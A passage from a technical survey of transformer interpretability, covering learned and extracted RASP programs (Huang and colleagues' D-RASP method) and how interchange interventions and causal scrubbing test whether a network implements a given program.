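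The intended program for reversal does fit within the constraints. It finds the length of the input, computes the mirror image of each position and fetches the token from there. Friedman and colleagues set up the two attention heads by hand, chose which variables the MLP would read, and let training fill in the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9% accuracy and the third 80.8%, compared with about 24% when everything started out random. For three of the four attention settings, starting just that one at random kept accuracy below 45%. The network could express the program, so the main obstacle was probably finding it by gradient descent.

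In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks and found that the loss in accuracy was larger than it had looked in earlier work, which scored each output token separately. When listing tokens by frequency, their best network got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. When adding one- or two-digit numbers, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%. Changes to the training examples and other settings later raised the share of correct sums to 76.3%. The small losses in Weiss and colleagues' bracket tasks may also be understated, because accuracy there is also measured per token.

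Forcing the mapping can itself make the extracted program less accurate than the network. Partway through training, while its heads could still blend variables, one addition network got 90.5% of sums completely right. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted from the same weights gave the right digits only 14.2% of the time, because the network relied on blends that the discrete program could not reproduce.

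Restricting the parts can also make programs longer. Lee and colleagues' hand-written addition program uses n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers, because a column whose digits sum to nine passes on whatever carry it receives. They do not claim that this program is the shortest possible.

It is possible to know what each part of a program does and still not understand its algorithm. Lee and colleagues examined a program with 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code that lists tokens by frequency. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. One head correctly counts four 4s. But the final step scores each possible answer by adding up weighted contributions from all the variables, and this count lowers the score for 3 by 8.6 points and the score for 4 by only 1.4. Without that contribution, 3 would have narrowly won. Lee and colleagues could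 trace this mistake but did not recover how the program ranks tokens.

### Where ordinary networks depart from the mapping

Ordinary training doesn't impose these constraints. Thurnherr and Riesen describe compiled weights as very sparse and trained weights as dense and unstructured. A trained network might run a program without having one part per operation, for several reasons.

Several heads can share an operation. The outputs of all the heads in a layer add together in the residual stream, so two heads could each write half of the carry, and the MLP after them would receive all of it. Neither head computes the carry alone, and overwriting the output of one of them leaves a carry of 1/2, which is not a value the carry can take in the program. Larger networks may divide an operation among more components. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and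 Toneva, 2026) cites a study by Tigges and colleagues of how the Pythia language models identify which person in a sentence received something. The larger models used more components, even though the procedure appeared to be the same.

Conversely, one head can serve several operations. Weiss and colleagues' layout rule allows this when two `aggregate` operations in the same layer use the same selector. For example, a head that attends to later 0s could output both that one exists and its position. Trained heads can mix operations further, because their queries and keys both contain information about tokens and positions. When Huang and colleagues translate trained networks into their own dialect, D-RASP, a single first-layer head initially becomes four selectors and two output variables.

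Values also persist after the network has used them. In the compiled carry network, the carry's coordinate still holds the carry after the final MLP has read it, but changing the carry affects the answer only if the change comes before that MLP. In a deeper network, one layer might compute the carry and another use it three layers later, and a researcher could read it off anywhere in between. Finding the carry in some layer therefore does not show that this layer computes it or that any later layer uses it. A direct mapping has to specify where the network writes and reads each value.

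Finally, variables can overlap. A network can store more variables than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles, which researchers call superposition. If the directions for two variables are 60 degrees apart, writing a 1 along one of them adds 1/2 to the reading of the other. This does little harm if the two are rarely active together, but the variables no longer have separate groups of neurons.

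*Tracr* reports an experiment that produces this kind of overlap on purpose. The researchers compressed the residual stream of compiled networks into fewer dimensions, using a single matrix that every head and MLP used for reading and writing. They trained only that matrix to reproduce the compiled network's final output and its output at every layer.

One of the programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are an "x". Its compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, but 6 dimensions were enough for essentially the same performance. With 8 dimensions, the most important variables, such as the fraction itself, mostly kept their own dimensions. Tokens that don't affect the answer were no longer represented. The position coordinates overlapped, which they can do with little loss because only one is active at a time.

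The other program sorts distinct numbers by working out each number's destination and then moving it there. After compression, the network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled network stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The difference arose because the compiled network has one coordinate for each possible destination, while the compressed network seemed to store the destination as a number in a single dimension.

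The researchers concluded that compressed networks may not stay faithful to the original program, so the compiler's labels could no longer serve as ground truth for them. The labels do fail, but this is weak evidence that the program has changed. Causal abstraction lets the analyst use any function to map a group of neurons to a program value, so two networks can store "third place" in different formats and still represent the same value. Cosine similarity compares only the formats. Testing whether the compressed network still runs the program would require changing the stored destination and checking whether the number moves to the matching place. The experiment compared activations and did not include this test.

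### What a failed mapping rules out

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head computes the carry, then deletes that head and finds that the network still adds 1 correctly. The claim is wrong, or at least incomplete, because another part of the network must be able to do the head's job. But the network may still compute a carry. The carry program can be implemented in one layer or two, and a researcher who expected one implementation would miss the carry in a network that uses the other.

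The kind of part the mapping names also matters. We could rotate the residual stream of the compiled carry network and adjust the weights to compensate. Every head would attend to the same positions and every output would stay the same, but the carry would be spread over many coordinates. The rotation would therefore break a mapping from variables to individual coordinates but not one from operations to heads.

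Sun and Toneva deliberately built many such variations. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list first, and others look for duplicates. For each program, they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights, using a technique from Gupta and colleagues that keeps the underlying program fixed. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. If running a program required one particular layout, most of these networks would not count as running theirs.

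There is also some evidence that ordinarily trained transformers can contain a program's values even when nobody has matched its operations to heads. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* reports that, for several tasks, linear probes could read the intermediate values of a RASP-L program from a trained transformer's activations. Interventions showed that the directions the probes found were crucial for accuracy.

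Some failures do count against the program itself. The RASP program for sorting counts how many tokens belong before each one, then uses these counts to move the tokens. The count made at one position must therefore affect the output at other positions. Weiss and colleagues' one-layer sorting networks move information between positions only once, and the counts are not ready until then. If each program variable must stay at its own position, these networks cannot run the two-step program under any rearrangement of heads or change of coordinates.

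## Extracting a program from a trained network's weights

Researchers who test their own guess at a network's program can find that the guess is wrong, as with the one-layer sorting networks, and still not know what the network does instead. Huang and colleagues start from the weights of an ordinarily trained transformer, rewrite it as a very long program that computes the same thing, then shorten the program until a person can read it. Earlier methods needed special networks. Thurnherr and Riesen recovered programs only from compiled weights, and Friedman and colleagues constrained the architecture before training.

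### From weights to program lines

In D-RASP, Huang and colleagues' dialect of RASP, variables hold a vector at each position. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. `token` has one coordinate per symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol at that position and 0s elsewhere, and `pos` does the same for position numbers. `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a true or false, using a matrix with an entry for every combination of query value and key value. `aggregate` adds the scores from one or more selectors, applies softmax, and averages a variable using the resulting weights. The softmax lets D-RASP reproduce a real head's attention exactly. `element_wise_op` applies RASP's elementwise operation to vectors, and `project` uses a matrix to turn a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

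Take a network with one layer and one head. Its residual stream starts as E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the embedding tables for tokens and positions. If Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, its score for query position i and key position j is:

score(i, j) = (E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E·token(j) + P·pos(j))

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and each becomes a selector:

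| Selector | At the query position | At the key position | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s1` | token | token | EᵀQᵀKE |
| `s2` | token | position | EᵀQᵀKP |
| `s3` | position | token | PᵀQᵀKE |
| `s4` | position | position | PᵀQᵀKP |

The four selectors add up to exactly the head's original score, but they are much easier to read. The hidden coordinates inside Q and K have no obvious meaning, whereas each row and column of the matrix for `s1` stands for a symbol. For example, one entry shows how strongly a 9 attends to a 10.

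The head's output splits in the same way, into two new variables. The first, `a1`, averages `token` over the attended positions, so it records how much attention each symbol received. The second, `a2`, averages `pos`. The head adds a fixed linear function of these two variables to the residual stream. The program keeps a separate variable for each contribution, whereas the network stores only their sum.

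In a deeper network, a second-layer head can average `a1` again, which creates a variable for the path from the token through both heads. Every path through the residual stream gets its own variable in this way. The MLPs are less transparent. The translation treats each one as a single function of all its inputs and leaves its output in the network's own coordinates.

Huang and colleagues prove that this program has the same input-output behaviour as the network if layer normalisation is linear. They also prove that a fixed linear formula recovers the residual stream at every layer from the program's variables.

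### Layer normalisation and the length of the program

Before each attention step and each MLP, a GPT-2-style transformer normalises the residual stream. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights. The standard deviation depends on all the contributions to the stream, so dividing by it would make a token's effect on an attention score depend on everything else in the stream. The score would no longer split into separate terms.

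Huang and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with learned constants. This makes normalisation a linear operation that they can merge into the neighbouring matrices. They count the assumption as satisfied if the altered network still matches the original on at least 90% of inputs. So the translation is exact for the altered network, which may differ somewhat from the one they trained.

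The program for one layer and one head has 13 lines. Program length grows exponentially with depth, because every head makes a new version of every existing variable. With four heads, attention turns n variables into 5n. Huang and colleagues also give each variable its own MLP where they can, which doubles the number. The two starting variables become 20 after one layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a selector for every pair of variables it might compare, and the 2,000 variables entering the fourth layer make 4 million pairs. Huang and colleagues count 56 lines for a four-head network with one layer and 16,201,616 for one with four layers.

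A program this long is the network in another notation. It reverses the abstractions discussed earlier, which had fewer variables than the network. This program has more, and the residual stream summarises them. If we change a variable in the program, we can derive algebraically a change to the residual stream that has the same effect on everything downstream. We therefore don't need an experiment to confirm that the program matches the network, but we haven't yet learned a simple algorithm from it.

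### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out millions of lines by pruning in stages. They start with connections between whole components, such as the one from a first-layer head to the queries of a third-layer head. To cut a connection, they replace what it carries with a constant vector that is the same for every input and position, which removes any information about the input. They use gradient descent to choose the constants and which connections to cut, with a loss that penalizes both differences between the pruned network's outputs and the original's and each connection kept.

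They then unfold the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those. At this stage they also try to replace each MLP that reads several variables with a sum of new MLPs that each read one variable. Finally, they remove individual selectors.

Next they try to replace the remaining learned matrices with primitives, which are simple operations from a hand-made library. One primitive makes a position attend to any position holding the same symbol, another to the position just before it, and another to all positions equally. They try the primitives in a fixed order and accept the first that keeps agreement with the original network above 95% of what it was after pruning. MLPs have their own library, including a function that puts a 1 at the largest coordinate and 0s elsewhere.

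Primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. Huang and colleagues simplify the other matrices by pushing their entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. For an unexplained MLP, they list sample inputs next to the outputs each input favours. Much of the interpretation therefore depends on a person recognising patterns in tables.

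They measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same predictions as the original network at every scored position. They repeat the pruning with different penalties, count an extraction as successful if some program reaches 90%, and choose the shortest such program.

### The recovered programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers, one, two or four heads per layer, and a residual stream of 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best to longer inputs, sometimes with others for comparison, so the results describe promising networks more than typical ones.

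There were eleven algorithmic tasks. The table gives one network for each, with all accuracies in percent:

| Task | Layers, heads | Network's accuracy at 101–150 tokens | Match after pruning | Match with primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether 0 or 1 is more common | 1, 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the most frequent letter | 1, 4 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Do the 0-or-1 task for three interleaved strings | 4, 1 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
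| Count from one number to another | 1, 4 | 95 | 90 | 92 |
| Sort distinct numbers | 1, 1 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbol | 2, 1 | 99 | 92 | 94 |
| Reverse a string with no repeated symbol | 2, 1 | 99 | 96 | 95 |
| Copy a string with no repeated pair | 2, 4 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| Copy a string with repeats | 4, 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Parity | 4, 4 | 63 | – | – |
| Add binary numbers | 4, 2 | 0 | – | – |

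The 90% threshold applies before primitives replace matrices. In two other networks, this replacement lowered the match from 92% to 80% on the interleaved task and from 94% to 86% on the counting task.

The copying program is short enough to print, leaving out its special treatment of the markers that start, separate and end the strings:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
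s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
```

The first two lines store the preceding symbol at each position. The next two find the position whose stored symbol matches the current one, and fetch the symbol at that position. Suppose the network is copying 14, 23, 6, 9 and has just written 14. It searches for a position whose `a1` is 14, finds 23 there, and writes it. No symbol repeats, so there is only one such position in the original string. The bias favours stopping when the search finds nothing.

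Zhou and colleagues had hypothesised this mechanism for the task. Researchers call it an induction head and have found such heads in large language models. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. They leave testing this to future work.

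Other recovered programs are less familiar. After the sorting network writes a number, its one attention head attends mostly to the next larger number in the input, and the MLP makes that choice definite. The two-step program that people write for sorting in RASP does not appear. Finding the most frequent letter takes only three lines: average all the tokens, use each letter's share as its output score, and predict the letter with the highest score. The network whose full translation had 16 million lines reduced to the same three lines as the network whose translation had 56.

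Huang and colleagues also trained networks on 17 formal languages to predict which symbols could legally come next. They extracted programs for nine of the languages, with final match accuracies of at least 98%. Three of the nine need no attention, because the next legal symbols depend only on the current symbol or are always the same.

A more interesting network handles brackets nested at most four deep. Its attention head averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The MLP allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share lets the network convert the other shares into counts.

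The extracted programs do not depend much on where each operation is located in the network. Ten networks trained from different random seeds on the most-frequent-letter task had seven different patterns of surviving connections, but all gave the same program. Under a direct mapping to named heads, many of these networks would have counted as different implementations.

### Short programs and longer inputs

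Zhou and colleagues conjectured that generalisation is linked to short RASP-L programs, and later theory mostly uses C-RASP, the counting dialect. Huang and colleagues prove that programs in their own dialect, D-RASP, define exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs if they don't use `pos`, their values are rounded, and their matrices meet certain restrictions.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that an idealised learning procedure eventually generalises to longer inputs on any function that an extended C-RASP with positions can express. However, according to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), the training lengths required for C-RASP in general can grow faster than any computable function, but exponentially long inputs are enough for a fragment that matches fixed-precision transformers.

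Still, the theory predicts experimental results well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols remained highly accurate on strings of up to 500 for languages that C-RASP can express, but steadily lost accuracy on the others. The pattern held across random seeds. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account known to its authors.

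Whether a task has a suitable program can depend on whether the network may write intermediate steps before it answers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) gives a C-RASP program for parity that writes "even", then switches between "odd" and "even" once for each 1 in the input. Huang and colleagues' parity network had to answer in a single token, and it did not generalise.

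These results concern which tasks have programs and which networks succeed, while extraction is a way to study what successful networks compute. Across the algorithmic and language tasks, 22 had a network that generalised, and Huang and colleagues extracted a program for 17 of them. For the other six tasks, where no network generalised, they extracted none from the best networks. This is good evidence that generalising networks are more likely to contain a simple program, since networks of similar size that failed on longer inputs were usually hard to prune.

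The link between generalising and yielding a program is weaker in their experiment with random seeds, where they trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. For the interleaved task, they extracted programs from two networks, though none of the ten generalised. For reversal, they extracted nine programs but only eight networks generalised. For copying strings with no repeated pair, all ten networks generalised but only seven yielded programs. Some of these mismatches may be near misses, because both tests use a 90% cutoff, but they still contradict the rule that a network yields a program exactly when it generalises.

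### When extraction fails

Huang and colleagues regard their failure to extract programs from networks that do not generalise as a finding about those networks rather than a shortcoming of the method. Such a network probably relies on heuristics that cannot be written as a short program. As evidence, they report that most of the networks still needed a large share of their connections when they repeated the pruning with the original layer normalisation in place.

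Part of the difficulty, however, came from requiring programs to reproduce erratic behaviour on long inputs. Six networks were at least 99.4% accurate on inputs up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could extract programs from three of these networks. The other three still had almost no agreement once normalisation was linear. The programs for short inputs behaved differently from the networks on long inputs, so they could not explain why the networks failed on them.

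A lack of simple programs is a less plausible explanation for the five languages on which a network generalised but extraction failed. One is brackets nested at most three deep. The method found programs for depths two, four and twelve, so it would be odd if depth three had no similar solution. Another is strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four. For even lengths, the extracted program checks whether the distance between the current position and the start marker is even. A check for multiples of four would be only slightly more complicated.

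In all five cases, treating normalisation as constant changed too many of the network's predictions. The network might still run a simple program that includes dividing by the standard deviation, a step D-RASP cannot express under this assumption. Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss a short program if normalisation is not close to linear or if the MLPs cannot be split, but they say this appears to be uncommon. Five out of 14 generalising languages seems too many to dismiss, though for at least one of them the network may really have no short program to find. That language contains strings in which the last symbol other than a 2 is a 0, and theoretical results show that C-RASP cannot express it. The network made no errors on the test strings, but these did not include especially difficult ones, such as a 0 followed by a very long run of 2s.

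A failed extraction means that the search found no short program with constant normalisation that matched the network over the tested lengths. A network that is hard to prune might still run a simple program if many components jointly compute each variable.

### What matching outputs leaves open

Huang and colleagues call their results the most direct evidence so far that transformers internally implement simple RASP programs. They have good reason to, because they extract the programs from the networks' weights, which is much stronger evidence than matching outputs alone. By contrast, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) presents a method for building C-RASP programs from examples of accepted and rejected strings, without looking inside any network.

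But pruning loses the guarantee that came with the full translation. Cutting connections is a causal intervention that shows the network doesn't need the information they carried on most inputs, but it doesn't show that the remaining parts alone produce the original network's outputs. The pruned network also partly differs from the original because it contains learned constants, new MLPs and primitives, which the procedure selects for reproducing outputs.

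Redundancy is the clearest way this can go wrong. Suppose two heads each fetch the next symbol, and either would be enough. The penalty on connections favours removing one of them, which leaves a program with a single fetch and perfect match accuracy. Yet changing what the remaining head fetches in the original network might have no effect, because the other head still supplies the right answer. Something like this may happen in one of the counting networks, where two heads both retrieve the number at which to stop. Huang and colleagues think these heads probably supplement each other.

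We could test whether the original network implements the copying program by swapping two values of `a1`. With the input 14, 23, 6, 9, `a1` should hold 14 at the position of the 23, and 6 at the position of the 9. We could exchange these values in the original network, with nothing pruned and its usual normalisation, by changing what the first head contributes at each position. If the program is right, the network will then write 9 after 14, and 23 after 6. If the network still copies the string correctly, it has another route to the answer that the program leaves out.

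We could also test whether `a1` affects the output only through the second-layer head's keys. If it does, sending the exchanged values to those keys alone should have the same effect as exchanging them everywhere. Forcing that head to attend to a different position should make the network output the symbol at that position. The acceptance test for extracted programs includes none of these checks, which would compare the variables' effects as well as the final outputs. Researchers usually run such checks with interchange interventions, which copy internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another.

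## Testing an alignment by swapping internal values between inputs

An interchange intervention tests whether a specific place in a network holds a given program variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made it the last stage of a general method, in which one writes down a program, guesses where the network holds each variable, and checks each guess by swapping internal values between inputs.

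1. Choose a program variable, such as the leftmost carry, and a location in the network that might hold it, such as a group of neurons at one position.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record the activations at the location.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the location with the recorded activations and let the computation continue.
4. Run the program on the base with the variable set to the value it takes on the source.
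5. Compare the two outputs.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the program predicts.

We can use this procedure without knowing how the network encodes the variable, because the source run supplies the right activations. To set a carry directly, we would need to know, for example, that −1 stands for "no carry". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the translation from activations to values in the same way, by letting the activations that an input produces at the location stand for the variable's value on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations there but have different carries, no translation exists and the alignment fails.

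### One swap that separates two programs

Another program adds 1 to a binary number by finding the position p of the rightmost 0, copying every bit before p, writing 1 at p, and writing 0 everywhere after p. If there is no 0, it sets p to 0 and writes all 0s. It gives the same answer as the carry program for every number, but it writes constants where the carry program flips bits.

Take 101 as the base and 011 as the source:

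| | base 101 | source 011 |
|---|---|---|
| leftmost carry | 0 | 1 |
| p | 2 | 1 |
| output | 110 | 100 |

Both outputs start with 1. If we run the carry program on the base with the source's carry, the first output bit becomes 1 XOR 1, which is 0. If we run the other program on the base with the source's p, p is now the first position, so the program writes 1 there.

Suppose that a location in a trained network might hold either value. We copy its activations from the run on 011 into the run on 101 and look at the first output bit. A 0 is strong evidence that the location holds the carry, because the network would output 1 if it ignored the swap or copied the source's finished answer.

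For the same reason, a 1 is weak evidence for p. Swapping in the opposite direction helps:

| What the location holds | First bit, 011 swapped into 101 | First bit, 101 swapped into 011 |
|---|---|---|
| the carry | 0 | 0 |
| p | 1 | 0 |
| the finished answer | 1 | 1 |
| nothing the network uses | 1 | 1 |

A probe, a small model trained to read a variable from activations, could not distinguish the first two rows. The carry at a position is 1 exactly when p is at that position or to its left, so a probe that can read p can also read the carry. Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared probes with swaps in BERT, a language model they had trained to judge how two sentences are logically related. Probes could read the relation between the sentences' object phrases at almost every location tested, but swaps showed that the network used this information at only a few of them.

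Some programs make the same predictions as each other for every swap, so no choice of input pairs can tell them apart. This happens with the averaging program if we compare only its share of 1s with the carry.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

IIA is a percentage of pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs one includes. There are 64 ordered pairs of three-bit numbers. If we test a location for the leftmost carry and compare the first output bit, the scores are:

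| What the location holds | All 64 pairs | The 24 pairs whose carries differ |
|---|---|---|
| the carry | 100% | 100% |
| p | 87.5% | 75% |
| nothing the network uses | 62.5% | 0% |

A useless location scores 62.5% because the base and source have the same carry in most pairs, and in those pairs the program predicts no change. The problem is much worse for longer numbers. The leftmost carry of a random 16-bit number is 1 only when all 15 later bits are 1s, so a useless location would score over 99.99% on random pairs.

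Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling only pairs in which the variable differs. They give the chance level as 50% because their variables are binary. But for the carry, a swap with no effect would score 0 on such pairs, because changing the carry always changes the output bit. A score of 50% means the swap flips the output about half the time, as it would if it moved the input bit instead of the carry.

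Control experiments are a better guide to the chance score than a formula. When Lu and colleagues repeated their whole procedure, including learning the location from data, on an untrained network, all three variables scored about 50%. When they tried programs that end in AND or OR instead of XOR, the output variable's score fell from 97% to 52% and 54%, but the carry's score stayed at 96% in both cases. That is odd, because a program that ends in AND predicts different effects from changing the carry, so comparing final outputs should have lowered the carry's score too. This control probably shows less about the carry than about the output.

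But excluding pairs with equal carries also removes swaps that check whether the location holds anything besides the carry. For example, if the base is 111 and the source is 011, both leftmost carries are 1, so the carry program predicts that the first bit will stay 0. A network that stores p will write 1 instead.

A pair of inputs can also happen to give the same output under two hypotheses, so it can't distinguish them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduce their method with a network that adds three numbers, hypothesizing that it adds the first two before adding the third. Their base is 1, 2, 3 and their source is 4, 5, 6, so swapping in the sum of the source's first two numbers gives 9 + 3 = 12. But if the network adds the last two numbers first, swapping in the source's sum of those gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. With 4, 5, 7 as the source, the predictions would be 12 and 13.

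Careful pairing of source and base inputs may matter less when researchers use swaps to find a location than when they use them to test one. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), shuffling which source went with which base during training lowered IIA by 0.07 points in one setting and 1.34 in another.

### What an imperfect score means

IIA is now a standard measure. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it for all but one of its tasks on locating variables. Scores in real networks are rarely perfect, so it matters how one interprets a score of, say, 80%.

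Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes the AND of two inputs, x and y, which are 1 for true and 0 for false:

h1 = 0.45x + 0.05y

h2 = 0.05x + 0.5y

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when x and y are both true and never exceeds 1 otherwise, so the network always computes "x and y" correctly. The hypothesis is that h1 holds x and h2 holds y.

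Suppose the base is x = 0, y = 1 and the source is x = 1, y = 0. Swapping in the source's x should give 1 AND 1, which is true. But the swap combines the source's h1 of 0.45 with the base's h2 of 0.5, a pair of values that no real input produces. They add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Each neuron's value also depends slightly on the other input, and the sum passes the threshold only when both of these small contributions are present.

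There are 16 ordered pairs for each of the two variables, or 32 swaps. The network fails 6 of them, for an IIA of 81.25%. Even two neurons that had no effect on the output would have scored 75%, because 24 of the 32 swaps should leave the output unchanged according to the program. On the 8 swaps that should change the output, the network gets only 4 right.

An intermediate score can also come from a location that holds a different variable. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to evaluate (A AND B) OR C, where A, B and C are comparisons between input tokens. They tested whether a location partway through the network held the final answer, and got an IIA of about 78%.

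To find out why, they linked two inputs whenever swaps between them worked in both directions, then searched for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs were linked. In the main group, A AND B was nearly always false, so the answer nearly always equaled C. The location apparently held only C. That fits the score, since such a location would get about 81% on random inputs.

Li and colleagues then added A AND B to the program as a separate variable and found a location in the network that matched it almost perfectly. They conclude that the network computes (A AND B) OR C rather than (A OR C) AND (B OR C), which gives the same outputs but never computes A AND B.

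High scores within a group can be misleading. The second group in this experiment contains the inputs on which A AND B is true. The answer is true for all of them, so swapping values between them should never change it, and even a useless location would pass. The same problem affects the test of whether a location in Llama-3.1-8B holds the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but around 98% within groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps between cities with the same language should also leave the answer unchanged.

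The third experiment is more convincing. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten statements about who filled which container with what, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the network finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. The hypothesis held up well for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in the middle. Swapping values between the first and last statements does change the answer, so a location in the network that had no effect on the answer would fail this test.

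Geiger, Lu and colleagues had anticipated the problem. In a similar search on BERT, they ran all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and accepted a group of examples only if at least one swap within it should change the output. This requirement is weak, and a separate score for such swaps would be more informative.

### How swapping falls short of the full definition

A perfect IIA is a weaker condition than causal abstraction as defined earlier, because swaps only test values that real inputs produce. In the AND network, h1 only takes the values 0, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, so swaps do not test what the network would do if h1 were 0.3. This may not matter for explaining how the network handles real inputs, but it matters for controlling the network by setting internal values to chosen numbers.

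IIA also compares only outputs, so a program can contain invented steps and still pass if those steps never affect its output, as Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) point out in *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods*. If a network's output is constant, for example, any program with the same constant output passes, whatever its internal steps. Checking the program's other variables after each swap would expose the invented steps, but that requires an explicit translation from activations to values, which swapping was meant to avoid.

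Testing one variable at a time misses more errors. Jenner and colleagues describe a network that computes its answer in several identical copies and takes a majority vote, so changing one copy never changes the result. A program that assigns the copies different jobs can pass every test that swaps only one of them, as long as its output also stays the same when any one variable changes. Swapping several copies at once, each from its own source input, reveals the mistake.

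But the number of combinations grows quickly. The hand-built equality network described earlier has two intermediate variables and 81 possible inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count 6,561 swaps for one variable and 531,441 for both variables with separate sources. For 16-bit numbers, a single variable has over 4 billion pairs, so researchers have to take samples, and random samples can easily miss a rare failure. Lu and colleagues use 1,000 held-out pairs for each variable at each position.

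### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a related method from Redwood Research, makes only swaps that should leave the program's values unchanged. To test the carry, it would replace the activations from 111 with those from 011, since both have a leftmost carry of 1, and check that the network behaves as before. It would not swap the carry from 011 into 101, because that would change the carry's value. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations of parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, which an ordinary IIA test leaves unchanged.

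Unlike ordinary swaps, causal scrubbing also treats two routes from one part of the network to the output as separate copies, and can give each a different source. This lets it test more specific claims, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

Causal scrubbing is more lenient in other ways. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a "program" in which every part just stores everything it receives. Causal scrubbing only tests swaps that leave the program's values unchanged, and this program allows none, so it always passes.

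Causal scrubbing also compares averages over many inputs, so errors can cancel out. Suppose a network stores p, but we hypothesize that it stores the leftmost carry. Swapping 011 into 111 changes the first output bit from 0 to 1, and swapping 111 into 011 changes it from 1 to 0. The bit's average stays the same, so the false hypothesis passes. If we instead measure how often the bit is correct, both errors count, and accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%. Researchers usually apply causal scrubbing to the network's loss, which would also reflect both errors.

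### Training networks to pass the test

A swap can also serve as a training example. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this interchange intervention training. The researcher picks a program and decides in advance which part of the network should hold each variable. During training, the researcher swaps internal values between inputs, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to move its output towards the program's prediction. In the AND example, one such update raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

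They tested this on a task with four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three to report. The training images left out certain digits at certain places, and the test images contained them. The table gives the results in percent:

| Training method | Accuracy on test images | IIA on training images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
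| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| The same, but without swaps between places in the grid | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |

The network in the last row passed almost every swap between training images but very few between test images, so an IIA score may not hold for inputs other than those it was measured on. The success in the third row depended on swaps between different grid positions, which taught the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appeared. Swapping the digits in the images themselves worked nearly as well.

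The gains were smaller in a second task, following written commands in a grid world, where accuracy on action sequences of new lengths rose from 5.7% to 10.2%. In a third task, judging how two sentences are logically related, BERT reached nearly 100% on both accuracy and IIA when the chosen location was in the middle or later layers. Training on extra sentences also gave perfect accuracy, but IIA at the chosen location was very low.

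When the loss on all swaps reaches zero, a program with one intermediate variable is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. But the guarantee covers only the parts that the researcher assigned to the program. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that training never touches the other parts, which can still affect the output.

They illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2, in which one node computes 3x + 2, a second adds x, and a third subtracts x. The second and third nodes cancel, so the output is always right, and swapping the first node's value between inputs always has the predicted effect. But swapping the second node's value alone changes the output, which shouldn't happen if the first node alone determines it.

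Gupta and colleagues therefore propose strict interchange intervention training, which also swaps the parts that the program doesn't use and penalises any change in the output. They measure success with a second score, the share of these swaps that leave the output unchanged.

### Networks with known programs

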